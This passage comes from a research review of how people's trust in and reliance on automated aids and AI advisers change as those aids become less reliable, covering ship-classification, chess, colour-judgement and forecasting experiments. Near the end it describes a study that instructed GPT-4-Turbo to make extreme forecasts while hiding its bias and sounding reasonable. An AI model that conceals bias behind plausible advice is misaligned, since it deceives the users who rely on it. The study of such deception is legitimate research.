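| Aid's latest answer | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Estimate the student reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before these cases | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 90% |
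| Wrong | 87% | 59% | 29 points | 87% |
| Wrong | 85% | 38% | 47 points | 38% |
| Right | 85% | 60% | 25 points | 85% |

The student's opinion of the aid drops sharply after the second error and recovers almost fully after the next correct answer. Someone watching the slider might conclude that the student had noticed a fault and then changed their mind. The fast learner can react within a case or two, often before a perfect observer would have enough evidence, but it can't distinguish two unlucky errors from the start of a lasting fall.

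This model had the best score in seven of the eight groups. It also came first in the eighth, the low-start group of the second experiment, once Strickland and colleagues excluded one student with unusual answers. One rival model, in which students give every past case equal weight, did badly. Equal weighting is right only if the aid's reliability never changes. Suppose an aid is right on 90% of 1,000 ships and then on 50% of the next 40. The average over the whole record is still 88%, while the estimate of a learner with a rate of 0.03 has fallen to about 62%. A long good record can therefore delay an observer who gives every case equal weight more than it delays people who gradually forget the past.

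### Falls that students did not learn from

Students varied a great deal. For 83% of them, one model fit clearly better than the others. For some of these students, it was a model without learning, in which the student's estimate stays the same apart from random variation. In the third experiment, this result became much more common as the fall in the aid's reliability got smaller. The table shows how common it was, alongside a rough calculation of where the slow learner's estimate would go, based on each group's average slow rate and starting estimate.

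| Fall in the aid's reliability | Average slow rate | Slow estimate before the fall | Slow estimate after 40 ships at the lower level | Clearly classified students who did not learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 0.01 | 81% | 78% | 9 of 19 (47%) |
| 90% to 50% | 0.02 | 86% | 66% | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| 90% to 30% | 0.04 | 89% | 41% | 1 of 23 (4%) |

(The head counts are the ones that fit the published percentages.)

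A perfect observer could have detected the fall to 70% from forty ships, but a typical student in the small-drop group would hardly have changed their opinion of the aid. The slow estimate would have fallen by only about three points, and the fast learner would rarely have become active. With that group's average values, the two estimates move far enough apart only after three errors in a row, which is uncommon when the aid makes three errors in ten.

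The 47% classed as not learning may include students who learned a little, because the scores that Strickland and colleagues used to compare models include a penalty for each extra adjustable number. When the aid changes less, there is less to learn, and slight learning is harder to tell from none. A steady estimate was also reasonable in this group. The aid was right on 85% of the 160 ships overall, so a student who answered 85% every time was never more than 15 points out.

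Strickland and colleagues suggest that some of these students may not have been trying, which is probably true of a few. But uninterested students should turn up about equally often in all three groups, and a difference as large as nine of 19 against one of 23 would be very unlikely to arise by chance, so the size of the fall evidently mattered.

A changing estimate doesn't prove that a student noticed a change in reliability, though. In the group whose aid stayed at 75% throughout, only three of the 23 clearly classified students fell into the no-learning class. Most of the others kept adjusting their estimates in response to the latest outcomes. Ten of them were best described by a model in which the student's answer depends either on one remembered case or on an average of past cases.

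Its inventors summed up the model closest to noticing in the everyday sense as "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". A person keeps one estimate of the aid's reliability until the evidence shows that it must be wrong, then decides that the aid changed at some point and starts counting again from there. This roughly approximates what the perfect observer does. In the third experiment, the model was the best fit for only eight of the 65 clearly classified students, but it fitted ten of 27 in the high-start group of the second experiment, where the aid's reliability swung between 95% and 55%.

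These counts may be too low because of the slider. In the earlier research that favored this model, the slider stayed where the participant had last put it. Leaving it there took no effort, so people may have seemed to keep one estimate while their opinion was drifting. Resetting the slider to 50 removes that temptation but makes people move it after every case, and small differences between movements can look like learning. Strickland and colleagues also think that experts who have seen thousands of cases might behave more like the "ain't broke" model. Once people are sure how good an aid is, they have little reason to keep updating their opinion unless something striking happens.

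### After the aid recovers

Hutchinson and colleagues found that students who had been through a spell of low reliability gave lower estimates even after the aid was working well again. At least some of this effect could come from slow learning rather than a grudge against the aid. On the figures in the table, a student in the medium-drop group would have had an estimate of 86% before the fall. Forty ships after the aid had returned to 90%, the estimate would have recovered only to 79%, and it would take another 40 ships to reach its old level. A short fault can therefore reduce the benefit users get from a sound aid long after its repair.

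Students were more likely to accept the aid's advice when they thought the aid was more reliable than their own classifications. But after a period of low reliability, how often they accepted its advice no longer matched their estimates of its reliability. The learning model covers only those estimates, so it can't be used to predict how much a given loss of confidence in the aid would protect a user from its errors.

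### A chess adviser that turned bad

In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an AI suggested moves to 100 people who knew the rules of chess as they each solved 30 chess puzzles. For half of them, the AI gave good advice on 80% of the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the last ten, a fall as large as the largest in the ship experiments. For the other half, it gave good advice on 20% of the first 20 puzzles and 80% of the last ten.

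*Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the companion paper on the data set, explains how the researchers made the advice good or bad. They took positions in which the player could force checkmate in four moves and had Stockfish, a strong chess program, rank the possible moves. Good advice was the top move, and bad advice was the seventh-best, which they made sure always put the player at a disadvantage. Players first chose a move alone, then saw the suggestion and made a final choice. They learned whether that final move was advantageous, and rated their own and the AI's skill at making chess moves, each on a five-point scale.

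Players gained five points for a good final move and lost five for a bad one, and those who scored above 40 won extra money. Someone who copied every suggestion from the AI that got worse would have had 60 points after 20 puzzles but 30 at the end, too few to win the money.

A perfect observer would need only about four cases to detect a fall in reliability from 80% to 20%. But the chess players had less information than the students who classified ships. They learned whether their own final move was good, so they got feedback on the AI's suggestion only if they had followed it. Players who began to doubt the AI and stopped following it would also have stopped getting feedback on it.

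### What the fall cost

Liu used these data to develop a measure of how much of their performance people maintain when an aid gets worse. The baseline here is the share of good final moves on puzzles 11 to 20. The measure divides later results by that baseline and subtracts the average shortfall from one. A person who stays at the baseline scores 1, and a person who gets nothing right scores 0. Because the measure averages over the whole period after the fall, a long slump lowers the score more than a short one of the same depth.

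| Puzzles | AI's accuracy | Good final moves | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 20 | 80% | 70% | 100% |
| 21 to 25 | 20% | 21% | 30% |
| 26 to 30 | 20% | 33% | 47% |

The overall score was 0.385, a little over a third of the baseline. When Liu used all of the first 20 puzzles as the baseline, the score rose to 0.443. This implies players made good final moves on only about half of the first ten puzzles, compared with 70% of the next ten, so they may still have been learning to use the AI just before it failed. The partial recovery of 12 percentage points in the last five puzzles was statistically reliable.

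The moves that players chose before seeing any advice showed no comparable decline. Tiredness and a loss of interest would have affected those moves too, so they probably didn't cause the decline in final moves. Liu checked this by comparing the two groups, and found that the odds of a good final move fell about tenfold in the group whose AI got worse, relative to the group whose AI got better. The second group's improvement exaggerates the fall. A third group whose AI never changed would have been a better baseline.

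As with the altered ChatGPT diagnoses, the drop from 70% to 21% reflects the loss of good advice as well as the failure to notice bad advice. Even a player who noticed the change immediately would have lost the good advice, and a rough calculation suggests that this loss accounts for most of the drop. Suppose that players followed the AI on the same share of puzzles before and after the change, whether its advice was good or bad, and otherwise relied on their own judgment. To score 70% and then 21%, they would have had to follow it on about 81% of puzzles and make a good move on about 24% of the rest. A player who ignored the AI from puzzle 21 on would therefore have got about 24% right, barely more than the 21% that players actually managed.

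These are hard puzzles, so a low figure for unaided play is believable, but the figure is only inferred, and players may have been better on their own than it indicates. The data set records whether each player's first, unaided move was good, so comparing those moves with the final ones could separate the two effects.

Liu's figure for recovery has the same problem. Of the 48 players in this group with a high enough baseline to measure recovery, four (8.3%) got back to at least 90% of their baseline in the last five puzzles. A player with an average baseline needed four good moves out of five to do this, and would have had to find about three of them without the AI's help, since it was right about once in five puzzles. Many of the other 44 could have known that the AI had become unreliable but lacked the skill to do without it.

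Players showed some sign of adapting. They made good final moves on 33% of the last five puzzles, more than they would have made by copying the AI or, if the calculation above is about right, by ignoring it. Some may have been learning to pick out the good suggestions. Equally, the last five puzzles may have been a little easier, or the AI's few good suggestions may have fallen among them.

### Blaming oneself

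Chong and colleagues found that players' confidence in themselves, not their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. A poor AI also made players less confident in themselves, according to *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, a summary by the researchers' own institution, Carnegie Mellon University. These findings suggest how a poor AI can keep its users, through what Chong and colleagues call a vicious cycle. A player who follows a bad suggestion and learns that the move was disadvantageous takes this as a sign of being bad at chess, and so relies on the AI even more for the next puzzle.

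The design of the experiment probably encouraged this. The feedback message described the player's move without mentioning the AI, and after reading it players first had to rate their own ability. The students classifying ships saw on one screen whether they and the aid had each been right, so they could hardly mistake the aid's errors for their own. That may be why their opinion of the aid did help predict whether they accepted its advice. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but a designer who wants users to notice a failing aid would do well to show them its results separately from their own.

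*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites the idea that self-confidence matters more than confidence in the AI, alongside research that found that people rely on AI more when they think it is highly accurate, particularly in areas they know little about. These results are compatible, because many casual players can't solve puzzles with a forced mate in four, and someone with no idea of the right move may well take a suggestion from an adviser they consider mediocre.

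The same researchers ran a similar experiment in which people designed a truss, a framework of bars like those that hold up roofs and bridges. The AI's accuracy again changed without notice, but the results did not fully match those from chess. Confidence in the AI did make people more likely to accept its suggestions, while self-confidence made them less likely to. Poor performance changed people's confidence in the AI, but good performance did not. Their self-confidence fell after the AI's accuracy changed, whether it had improved or worsened. Perhaps they sensed a change and attributed it to themselves, although tiring of the task would cause the same decline.

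### Does asking make people watch?

The students estimated the aid's reliability after every ship, up to 160 times, and the chess players rated their AI after every puzzle. Few users have to do this at work. Being asked reminds people that the aid may be wrong and makes them look at its latest result before continuing. Anyone who answers honestly is already doing much of the monitoring that the experiment is supposed to measure.

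Asking so often made it possible to measure how strongly people respond to a single error. Most earlier studies could not do this because they asked for an estimate only after a block of many cases. But the question may also have strengthened that response, because it was about the next ship and appeared on the same screen as the aid's latest success or failure. The same students might have given the last few ships much less weight if they had been asked once, at the end of a session, how reliable the aid had been.

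Researchers asked every group in the ship experiments for its opinion of the aid, so the effect of asking is unknown. It would be easy to measure, because students had to accept or reject the aid's advice on every ship anyway. Researchers could ask one group after every ship and another only at the end, and then compare how soon each group stopped accepting bad advice.

The question most likely speeds up learning somewhat without making people reliably vigilant. Nine of the 19 clearly classified students in the small-drop group gave estimates that showed no detectable learning, even after 160 reminders and seeing the right answer each time. These students also had no other task. Strickland and colleagues suggest that busy operators may stop tracking an aid's performance for a while and fall back on their earlier opinion of it. The slow learner closes half the gap in 23 cases, but for a busy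 operator, only the cases they had time to check would count toward those 23.

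## An aid that slides slowly from perfect to chance

The ship and chess aids got worse from one case to the next. An aid can also decline so gradually that no single moment stands out, as when dust builds up on a camera lens. Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada have run a series of experiments on this kind of decline.

Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares. The split was always 51 to 49. An aid recommended an answer for each of 300 images. For one group, it was right every time on the first 50 images, 90% of the time on the next 50, and so on down to 50%, which is chance. For the other group, it climbed from 50% to 100% in the same steps. After every ten images, participants used sliders to rate how far they agreed that they could trust the aid and how confident they were in their own ability.

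### Trust that fell whichever way the aid went

Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) ran the first of these experiments with 98 people, most of them from a psychology department's participant pool. The aid gave its recommendation first, then the image appeared for 1.2 seconds. Participants never learned the right answers. In the instructions, the researchers described the images as soil samples and warned that the aid's accuracy could vary from site to site.

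Trust fell in both groups. In the group whose aid got worse, trust started high and declined after a delay. In the group whose aid improved, trust fell steadily. The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, where the team worked, reports that it kept falling even after the aid became perfect. The lab suggests that people who start with a very poor aid soon decide that their own judgment is better and stop checking the aid. Without feedback, they have no way of learning that it has improved.

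A follow-up experiment partly supports this. Rittenberg and colleagues gave 49 new participants an aid that started at 70% accuracy. Participants' trust rose until the aid reached 100%, then levelled off. But during the first 50 images, these participants trusted their 70% aid less than the earlier group had trusted its 50% aid. The earlier group evidently didn't recognize at once how bad its aid was, so an immediate bad impression can't be the whole explanation.

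Participants' accuracy followed the aid's reliability in both of the original groups, so they must have used its advice at least sometimes. Because they saw the advice before the image, the experiment couldn't show when the advice had changed their minds.

### How often people switched to the aid's answer

Christopher Holland, Grace Perry and Heather Neyedli filled this gap in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*. Their participants answered first, then saw the aid's recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers measured reliance as the share of disagreements in which a participant switched to the aid's answer. Someone who disagreed with the aid on 20 images and switched on eight would score 40%. Images on which the participant and the aid agreed don't count, since there is no way to tell whether the advice had any influence.

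Participants again got no feedback. This time, trust didn't change reliably in either group, and the two groups trusted the aid about equally. Reliance fell by about 3 percentage points per block of 50 images in the group whose aid got worse, and rose by about 2 points per block in the other group. Neither trend was statistically significant by itself (p = 0.05 and p = 0.15, against a preset threshold of 0.01), but the difference between the groups was (p < 0.001).

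This can happen because the trends ran in opposite directions. The gap between them was 5 points per block, larger than either trend, but its random error was only about 1.4 times that of one trend. The test of the difference also picks up patterns that don't follow a straight line. If tiredness changed everyone's reliance in the same way, it would distort both trends but cancel out of the comparison.

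Even so, the shift in reliance doesn't prove that anyone noticed a change in the aid. A perfect aid disagrees with people only when they are wrong, which is when they tend to be less sure. An aid performing at chance also often disagrees with them when they are right and fairly sure. Someone who switches only when unsure would therefore switch less often as the aid declined, even if their opinion of it hadn't changed. Comparing how often people switched from right and from wrong first answers would help test this.

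Final accuracy followed the aid's accuracy much more strongly than reliance did, and it would have done so even if reliance had stayed the same. Suppose someone is right on 70% of images alone and switches to the aid's answer in 40% of disagreements. They would end up right 82% of the time with a perfect aid, but only 62% of the time with an aid that is right half the time, eight points worse than if they had ignored it.

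### The right answer after every image

People who never see the right answer can understandably miss an aid's decline. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli used the same gradual changes but showed 80 new participants the right answer after every image. The researchers expected trust to follow the aid's reliability.

People who started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout than people who started with one that was right half the time, and the researchers found no sign that the gap changed. By the last 50 images, the first group still trusted an aid that was now wrong half the time more than the second group trusted one that was now always right. People's own accuracy again followed the aid's, especially in the group whose aid got worse, which suggests that this group kept relying on it. Holland and Neyedli propose that people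 who see an aid perform well at the start make up their minds about it and then look at its later results less critically.

The published statistics probably overstate the evidence for the gap in trust. The reported F value, which compares the difference between the groups with the variation within them, is 28. But the test seems to have treated each person's average ratings from different blocks as if they came from different people. If individuals' ratings barely changed during the session, a test that allowed for this would give an F of about 5. An F that large would still be fairly unlikely to arise by chance (p of about 0.03), but the evidence would be much weaker. The researchers also took no ratings before participants used the aid, so they couldn't check whether the groups started out equally trusting.

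If the gap is real, slow learning can't explain it. The table applies the slow learner's rule from the ship experiments to the declining aid, for a user who starts out thinking the aid is perfect. The two learning rates are the average slow rates of students in the ship experiments who saw a fall from 90% to 75% (0.03) and from 90% to 70% (0.01).

| Images | Aid's reliability | Aid's errors | Estimate at the end, rate 0.03 | Estimate at the end, rate 0.01 |
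|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 51 to 100 | 90% | 5 | 92% | 96% |
| 101 to 150 | 80% | 10 | 83% | 90% |
| 151 to 200 | 70% | 15 | 73% | 82% |
| 201 to 250 | 60% | 20 | 63% | 73% |
| 251 to 300 | 50% | 25 | 53% | 64% |

Even the slower learner's estimate drops by 36 points. If a user of the improving aid started with an estimate of 50% and learned at the same slow rate, their estimate would pass the slower learner's during the fifth block and finish more than 20 points higher. Trust ratings needn't match reliability estimates, but it is surprising that they did not move in this direction at all.

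### Were the steps too small?

A drop of ten points is hard but possible to spot in 50 cases. In Tan and colleagues' analysis of people inspecting phone screens, a typical participant had about an even chance of reporting a ten-point loss within 40 screens. If the detector hadn't changed, the chance of a false report by then was about 2% to 7%, depending on the detector's starting level. The Dalhousie participants, who had not been told to look for a decline, would probably have done worse on any one step.

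However, participants had five drops in accuracy to notice, and those who got feedback could have compared 25 errors in the last block with none in the first. The small size of each drop can explain why people missed it as it happened. It can explain why they missed the overall decline only if they kept comparing the aid with its recent performance and forgot how it had started.

A good start may also make people slower to call a decline a fault. After 100 screens, Tan and colleagues' participants had an even chance of reporting a failure when a detector that started at 90% had lost about 4.6 points, but a detector that started at 75% had to lose only 2.5. Part of this difference is general caution about reporting failures, since people with the better detector also gave fewer false reports.

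### Was the task too hard?

Image difficulty matters a great deal when agreement is the only clue to the aid's reliability. Someone who is right 70% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the aid's, will agree with a perfect aid on 70% of images and with an aid at chance on 50%. A perfect observer who knew both figures would need about 34 images at the lower level to detect the change, so the last block should have been enough. But each step lowers agreement by only four points, and the same observer would need about 800 images to detect the first step alone.

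Many participants probably had less evidence than this. Holland, Perry and Neyedli recruited 139 people and kept 80, excluding those whose first answers were right less than 56.7% of the time. Random guessing would reach that score only about once in a hundred attempts. Someone just above the cut-off would need to see about 300 images at the lowest level to detect the whole fall from 100% to 50%, and the participants saw 50. Their flat trust ratings are therefore weak evidence that people are inattentive to an aid's decline.

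This explanation doesn't work for the experiment with feedback, where participants could count the aid's errors even if they couldn't tell blue from orange. They might still have been more forgiving of those errors because the colors were hard for them to tell apart.

### Were the ratings or the participants at fault?

A single slider is a crude measure of trust, but it can detect change. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), a similar slider detected changes in trust after individual trials. The same kind of question showed trust falling in the first Dalhousie experiment and rising in its follow-up.

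In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people classified images, some in a laboratory and some online, with advice that got worse for one phase of the session. The researchers expected trust to fall, but on a seven-point scale it rose after the decline, and distrust fell.

The wording of the question and the way people answer it may matter more than how fine the scale is. *Further perceptions of probability* (Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg, 2024) discusses experiments in which people watched a series of random outcomes and estimated the changing probability behind them. They often tracked it closely, keeping the same estimate for many trials and then changing it abruptly, but whether they did so depended on what they had been told about the task and how they gave their answers. The Dalhousie participants rated their trust, which is vaguer than a probability.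 Someone could notice that the aid was making more mistakes and still agree that it was trustworthy enough for a low-stakes task.

Careless participants are harder to rule out. Both experiments in which trust stayed flat recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. The exclusions in the first should have removed most people who were clicking at random, but they would also have removed people who tried hard and couldn't see the difference. The experiment with feedback mentions no exclusions. A participant who accepted every recommendation without looking would have produced much the same pattern the researchers found, with accuracy falling from 100% to 50% and trust staying wherever it had settled early on. Participants earned more for accurate answers, and the gap between the groups suggests that many were attentive at the start. Data on how often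 participants accepted the aid's advice in each block, and whether some always did, would help show how many were still attentive at the end.

### Separating speed from size

The students who classified ships also saw the right answer every time, and their estimates did move in the right direction when the aid's reliability changed abruptly. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues likewise found that people perceived how accurate a system was and adjusted their trust to match, with trust rising above roughly 70% accuracy and falling below it. The ship students differed from the Dalhousie participants in more than how suddenly the aid changed. They had a different task, came from a university, and estimated the chance that the aid's next answer would be right, so the comparison doesn't establish that people notice sudden changes and miss gradual ones.

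Larger changes are easier to judge when the speed of change is held constant. The performance of the robot arm that Furuya and colleagues showed to participants either stayed the same or changed instantly by 25 or 50 points. Participants correctly said whether it had got better or worse 48% of the time for the smaller changes and 67% for the larger ones. They could answer "better", "worse" or "no change", so guessing would have been right about a third of the time. Even a sudden 25-point change was therefore easy to misjudge, though participants typically decided after seeing the robot sort only five to seven objects.

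Researchers would have to vary both the speed and the size of the decline in one experiment to separate their effects. The Dalhousie task with feedback would need only a few more groups. An aid that slides from 100% to 50% makes 75 errors in 300 images, as does one that is perfect for 150 images and then drops to 50% for the rest. A second pair of groups could have an aid that ends at 80%, either after five steps of four points or after one drop halfway through, with 30 errors in each case. Each pair would then differ only in the speed of the decline, not in the number of errors. A fifth group, whose aid stayed perfect, would show how much trust drifts when accuracy is constant.

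Participants should estimate the aid's reliability as well as rate their trust, so the results can be compared with those from the ship experiments. Results from the last 50 images would need careful interpretation, because the sliding aid reaches its lowest level only there, while the other aid has by then been at that level for 100 images. Keeping both aids at the final level for another 100 images would show whether users of the sliding aid catch up with the other group or keep their first impression.

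## Forecasting advice with errors put in

The aids in the ship and color tasks gave answers that were either right or wrong. A forecast of a number, such as next month's sales or the height of a river, is almost always somewhat off, so users have to judge whether an error is larger than they should expect. They may also have to wait to see the error. If an aid issues a one-year forecast every month and gets worse in January, users won't see the first evidence until the following January, after eleven more bad forecasts.

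A large miss is stronger evidence than a small one that a forecaster has become less accurate. Suppose the forecaster's errors follow a bell curve, and their average size has either stayed the same or doubled. The table shows how a single miss changes the odds that it has doubled.

| Size of the miss, relative to the usual average error | Odds of a decline multiply by |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.6 |
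| Twice as large | 1.3 |
| Three times as large | 4 |
| Four times as large | 23 |

A miss four times the usual size is strong evidence that a forecast's errors have grown, but a miss twice the usual size is almost no evidence. Many real forecasts produce very large misses more often than a bell curve allows, and for them a miss four times the usual size is weaker evidence. A perfect observer would need about four outcomes on average to detect a doubling of the errors at odds of 20 to 1, and about 80 to detect a 20% rise.

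### Weight on advice

Researchers usually measure reliance on a numerical forecast by how far people move toward it:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone first expects a river to reach 200 cm, sees a forecast of 300 cm and settles on 230 cm, they have moved 30 of the 100 cm towards the forecast, which is a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it. The same weight applies to any error in the advice, so at 0.3, a fault that shifts the forecast by 10 cm shifts the final estimate by 3 cm.

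If an adviser's errors are typically r times as large as the user's, and the two err independently and without bias, the best weight to give the advice is 1/(1 + r²). That is 0.5 for an equally good adviser and 0.2 for one whose errors are twice as large. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) write in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* that people in experiments typically give advice a weight of only 0.30 to 0.35, which would suit an adviser whose errors are about 40% larger than their own. People who give a good adviser this little weight gain less than they could, but they also lose less if the advice gets worse.

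The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, and erratic when the two are close. Leffrang and colleagues also ignore the direction of the move, so someone who responds to a forecast of 300 cm by going from 200 cm down to 170 cm scores 0.3, as if they had moved toward the forecast. This could make distrust after a bad forecast look like reliance.

### One bad forecast among good ones

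In *Understanding algorithm aversion*, Prahl and Van Swol (2017) put bad advice into a run of good forecasts and labeled all the advice as coming from either a person or a computer. Overall, participants did not use the human's advice more than the computer's, but after the bad advice they reduced their use of the computer's advice more than the human's.

Prahl continued this work in a dissertation, *Mortal Versus Machine* (2018). Participants again judged automated advisers more harshly than human ones after bad advice, and the difference was larger when the automated adviser had replaced a human. If this holds in workplaces, people will be less patient with a program that takes over from an analyst than with one that was there from the start. That might help them catch faults, but it would also lead them to abandon sound programs.

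It can be reasonable to judge a computer's mistakes more strictly than a person's, because a program will repeat a mistake whenever the same circumstances recur, while a person may just have been careless once. This argument is weaker for a program that learns, and people seem to allow for that. In an experiment by Berger and others, cited by Leffrang and colleagues, people relied more on an algorithm after watching it improve.

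In their experiment, Leffrang and colleagues did not find that people reacted more harshly to an algorithm's error than to an expert's. They asked participants to forecast a river's level so that a city could stack its sandbags to the right height. Participants made a forecast, saw another labelled as coming from an algorithm or an expert, revised their own and then learned the true level. The advice was identical under both labels. In the first of ten rounds, the researchers planted an error so severe that following it cost participants 30% of their starting money. The advice in the other nine rounds was good.

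From the first round to the second, the weight participants gave the advice changed by about the same amount whether it was labelled as an algorithm's or an expert's. This is only weak evidence against Prahl and Van Swol's result, because with 84 usable participants the experiment could have missed a difference of about 0.25 in either direction, which is large when the average weight is 0.36. From the second round to the tenth, the weight on the algorithm's advice rose by 0.28 more than the weight on the expert's. That difference was borderline significant, and became somewhat clearer (0.32) when the researchers adjusted for participants' initial expectations.

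The screen may have helped the algorithm recover from its bad first forecast. Participants saw the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods beside each forecast, so they could tell that the first one was unusually bad and could judge later errors against that average. Few people who use real forecasts are shown such a figure.

### Early and late errors

An error seems to reduce new users' reliance on an algorithm more than established users'. Kim, Yang and Zhang (2023), in *When Algorithms Err*, introduced a substantial error either soon after people had started using a predictive algorithm or after extended use. The early error reduced reliance substantially and persistently, while the late one had a smaller, temporary effect. When users had more control over how they used the predictions, the timing of the error made no significant difference.

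People can reasonably react less to a late error than to an early one. Suppose someone's initial opinion carries the same weight as having seen five forecasts, four good and one bad, so they expect 80% of forecasts to be good. If the next forecast is bad, their estimate drops to 67%. If they see 20 good forecasts first, their estimate rises to 96%, and a bad one then lowers it only to 92%.

The lasting effect of an early error is harder to justify. Someone who sees an early error and then 20 good forecasts also ends up at 92%, because an average doesn't depend on the order of the cases. Users who give more weight to recent outcomes, as the students classifying ships did, should by then think better of the algorithm than users who have just seen it fail. Neither averaging nor favoring recent outcomes would produce a lasting penalty for an early error. The penalty looks more like the first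 impressions that seemed to persist among users of the gradually changing aids, even when those users saw every right answer.

Results from other experiments differ on how long the penalty lasts. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, had 208 people evaluate 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Participants' trust fell after both early and late errors but soon recovered. Their reliance fell only after early errors, as Kim and colleagues' results would suggest, and it also recovered. In a student experiment presented through the Berlin University Alliance, the timing of an error had no significant effect on how much weight participants gave the advice, although they trusted the aid more when the error came early. The students wondered whether most participants had noticed the errors. If they hadn't, the steady weights would reflect inattention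 rather than tolerance of errors.

In a trivia task at PNNL (2025), a US government laboratory, people's trust in a chatbot dropped immediately after it made an error, then recovered far more slowly than their ratings of how reliable its answers were. None of the three methods tried for repairing trust worked better than the others. The gap between the ratings may be reasonable, because the reliability rating concerned the answer on the screen while the trust rating concerned the chatbot as a whole, and a correct answer can deserve a high rating even if the chatbot was recently wrong.

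### Abandoning the better forecaster

People can also do worse by reacting to an aid's normal errors. The five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) used an undegraded statistical model that was imperfect but consistently outperformed the participants.

In three of the studies, the task was to predict how well business students had done compared with their classmates, using information from their applications. Success included promotions and raises two years after graduation, which an admissions officer would have to wait years to learn, so the researchers avoided the delay by using past students. In the first study, some participants saw the model's forecasts for 15 students alongside the true results, some made their own forecasts and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine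 their pay for ten more students. In the other two studies, the task was to rank US states by their number of airline passengers.

Participants' errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90% to 97% larger when they ranked states. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw beforehand, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose the model. Dietvorst and colleagues call this tendency algorithm aversion. It appeared even when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgment can't fully explain it.

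Some loss of confidence in the model was justified, at least among people who had expected near-perfection, because its forecasts of students' success missed by about 23 percentiles on average. In the first study, people who had seen neither forecaster rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.70. Those who had seen both rated the model at 2.63 and themselves at 2.66. Seeing the errors lowered people's confidence in the model but barely changed their confidence in themselves, even though their own errors were larger.

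Chance also misled some participants. Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. The published tests imply that only 61 of the 90 such people in the first study did. The other 29 had seen the model, though more accurate overall, fail to beat them over 15 forecasts, so it was reasonable for them to choose their own forecasts.

This excuse hardly applies to the airline task, where about 91% of those who saw both their own forecasts and the model's saw the model do better, and its errors were typically half the size of theirs. In the larger airline study, even people who had seen the model do better were less likely to choose it than people who had seen none of its forecasts. The smaller study found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. Participants in the larger study would have earned an average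 of 49 cents from the model's forecasts, compared with 30 cents from their own.

The all-or-nothing choice may exaggerate the aversion, because participants couldn't give the model partial weight. People also don't avoid algorithms in general. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, studied what happens after people have watched an algorithm err.

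### A single miss or the start of a decline

An aid that has just made one bad forecast may be sound, or it may have begun to fail. In the river and late-error experiments, good advice followed the bad, so the best response was to ignore the error. Dropping the aid at once would look rash in these experiments, although the same habit might protect a user from a lasting fault that could badly hurt someone who ignored it. Researchers can't use results like these to distinguish users who recognize an isolated error from those who pay no attention to errors.

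People respond to how often an aid is wrong. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues gave 577 people an AI that produced diagrams and set its error rate at 10%, 30% or 50%. People who saw more errors used it less. But a blanket dislike of errors would also lead people to use a worse aid less, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had that dislike even when the aid was the best option available.

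A better test would give two groups the same forecasts up to and including the first bad one. The aid would then return to its usual accuracy for one group and keep making errors of twice the usual size for the other. Users who overreact to noise would give the advice less weight after the bad forecast and keep the weight low in both groups, while inattentive users would not lower it in either. Only users who learn from the outcomes would restore the weight when the aid recovered and lower it further when the errors continued. Ten more forecasts would be a fair trial, since a perfect observer needs about four outcomes to detect errors of this size.

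### A chatbot told to forecast badly

Users who can't yet see any outcomes have to judge a forecast by its content. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested people in this position. In November 2023, 991 people answered six questions about the end of the year, more than five weeks away, with a chatbot's help. For one group, the researchers instructed GPT-4-Turbo to follow the methods of "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. For another, they told the same model to make extreme, overconfident forecasts, ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before), hide its bias and sound reasonable. A control group had an older, weaker chatbot with instructions not to forecast.

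The researchers also asked both GPT-4-Turbo assistants for forecasts directly. The biased assistant was further from the truth on all six questions. The table compares the errors in these forecasts with the average errors of the people in each group, in units of the spread of the control group's errors.

| Question | Good assistant's own forecast | Biased assistant's own forecast | People's error: control | People's error: good assistant | People's error: biased assistant |
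|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin's hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights worldwide | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers published in December | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
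| Dollar–ruble exchange rate | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

People's average error over the six questions was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant and 0.64 with the biased one. Both assistants therefore seemed to reduce error, by 24% and 28%, and the difference between them could easily have been due to chance. The group with the biased assistant did worse than the control group only on the exchange rate question.

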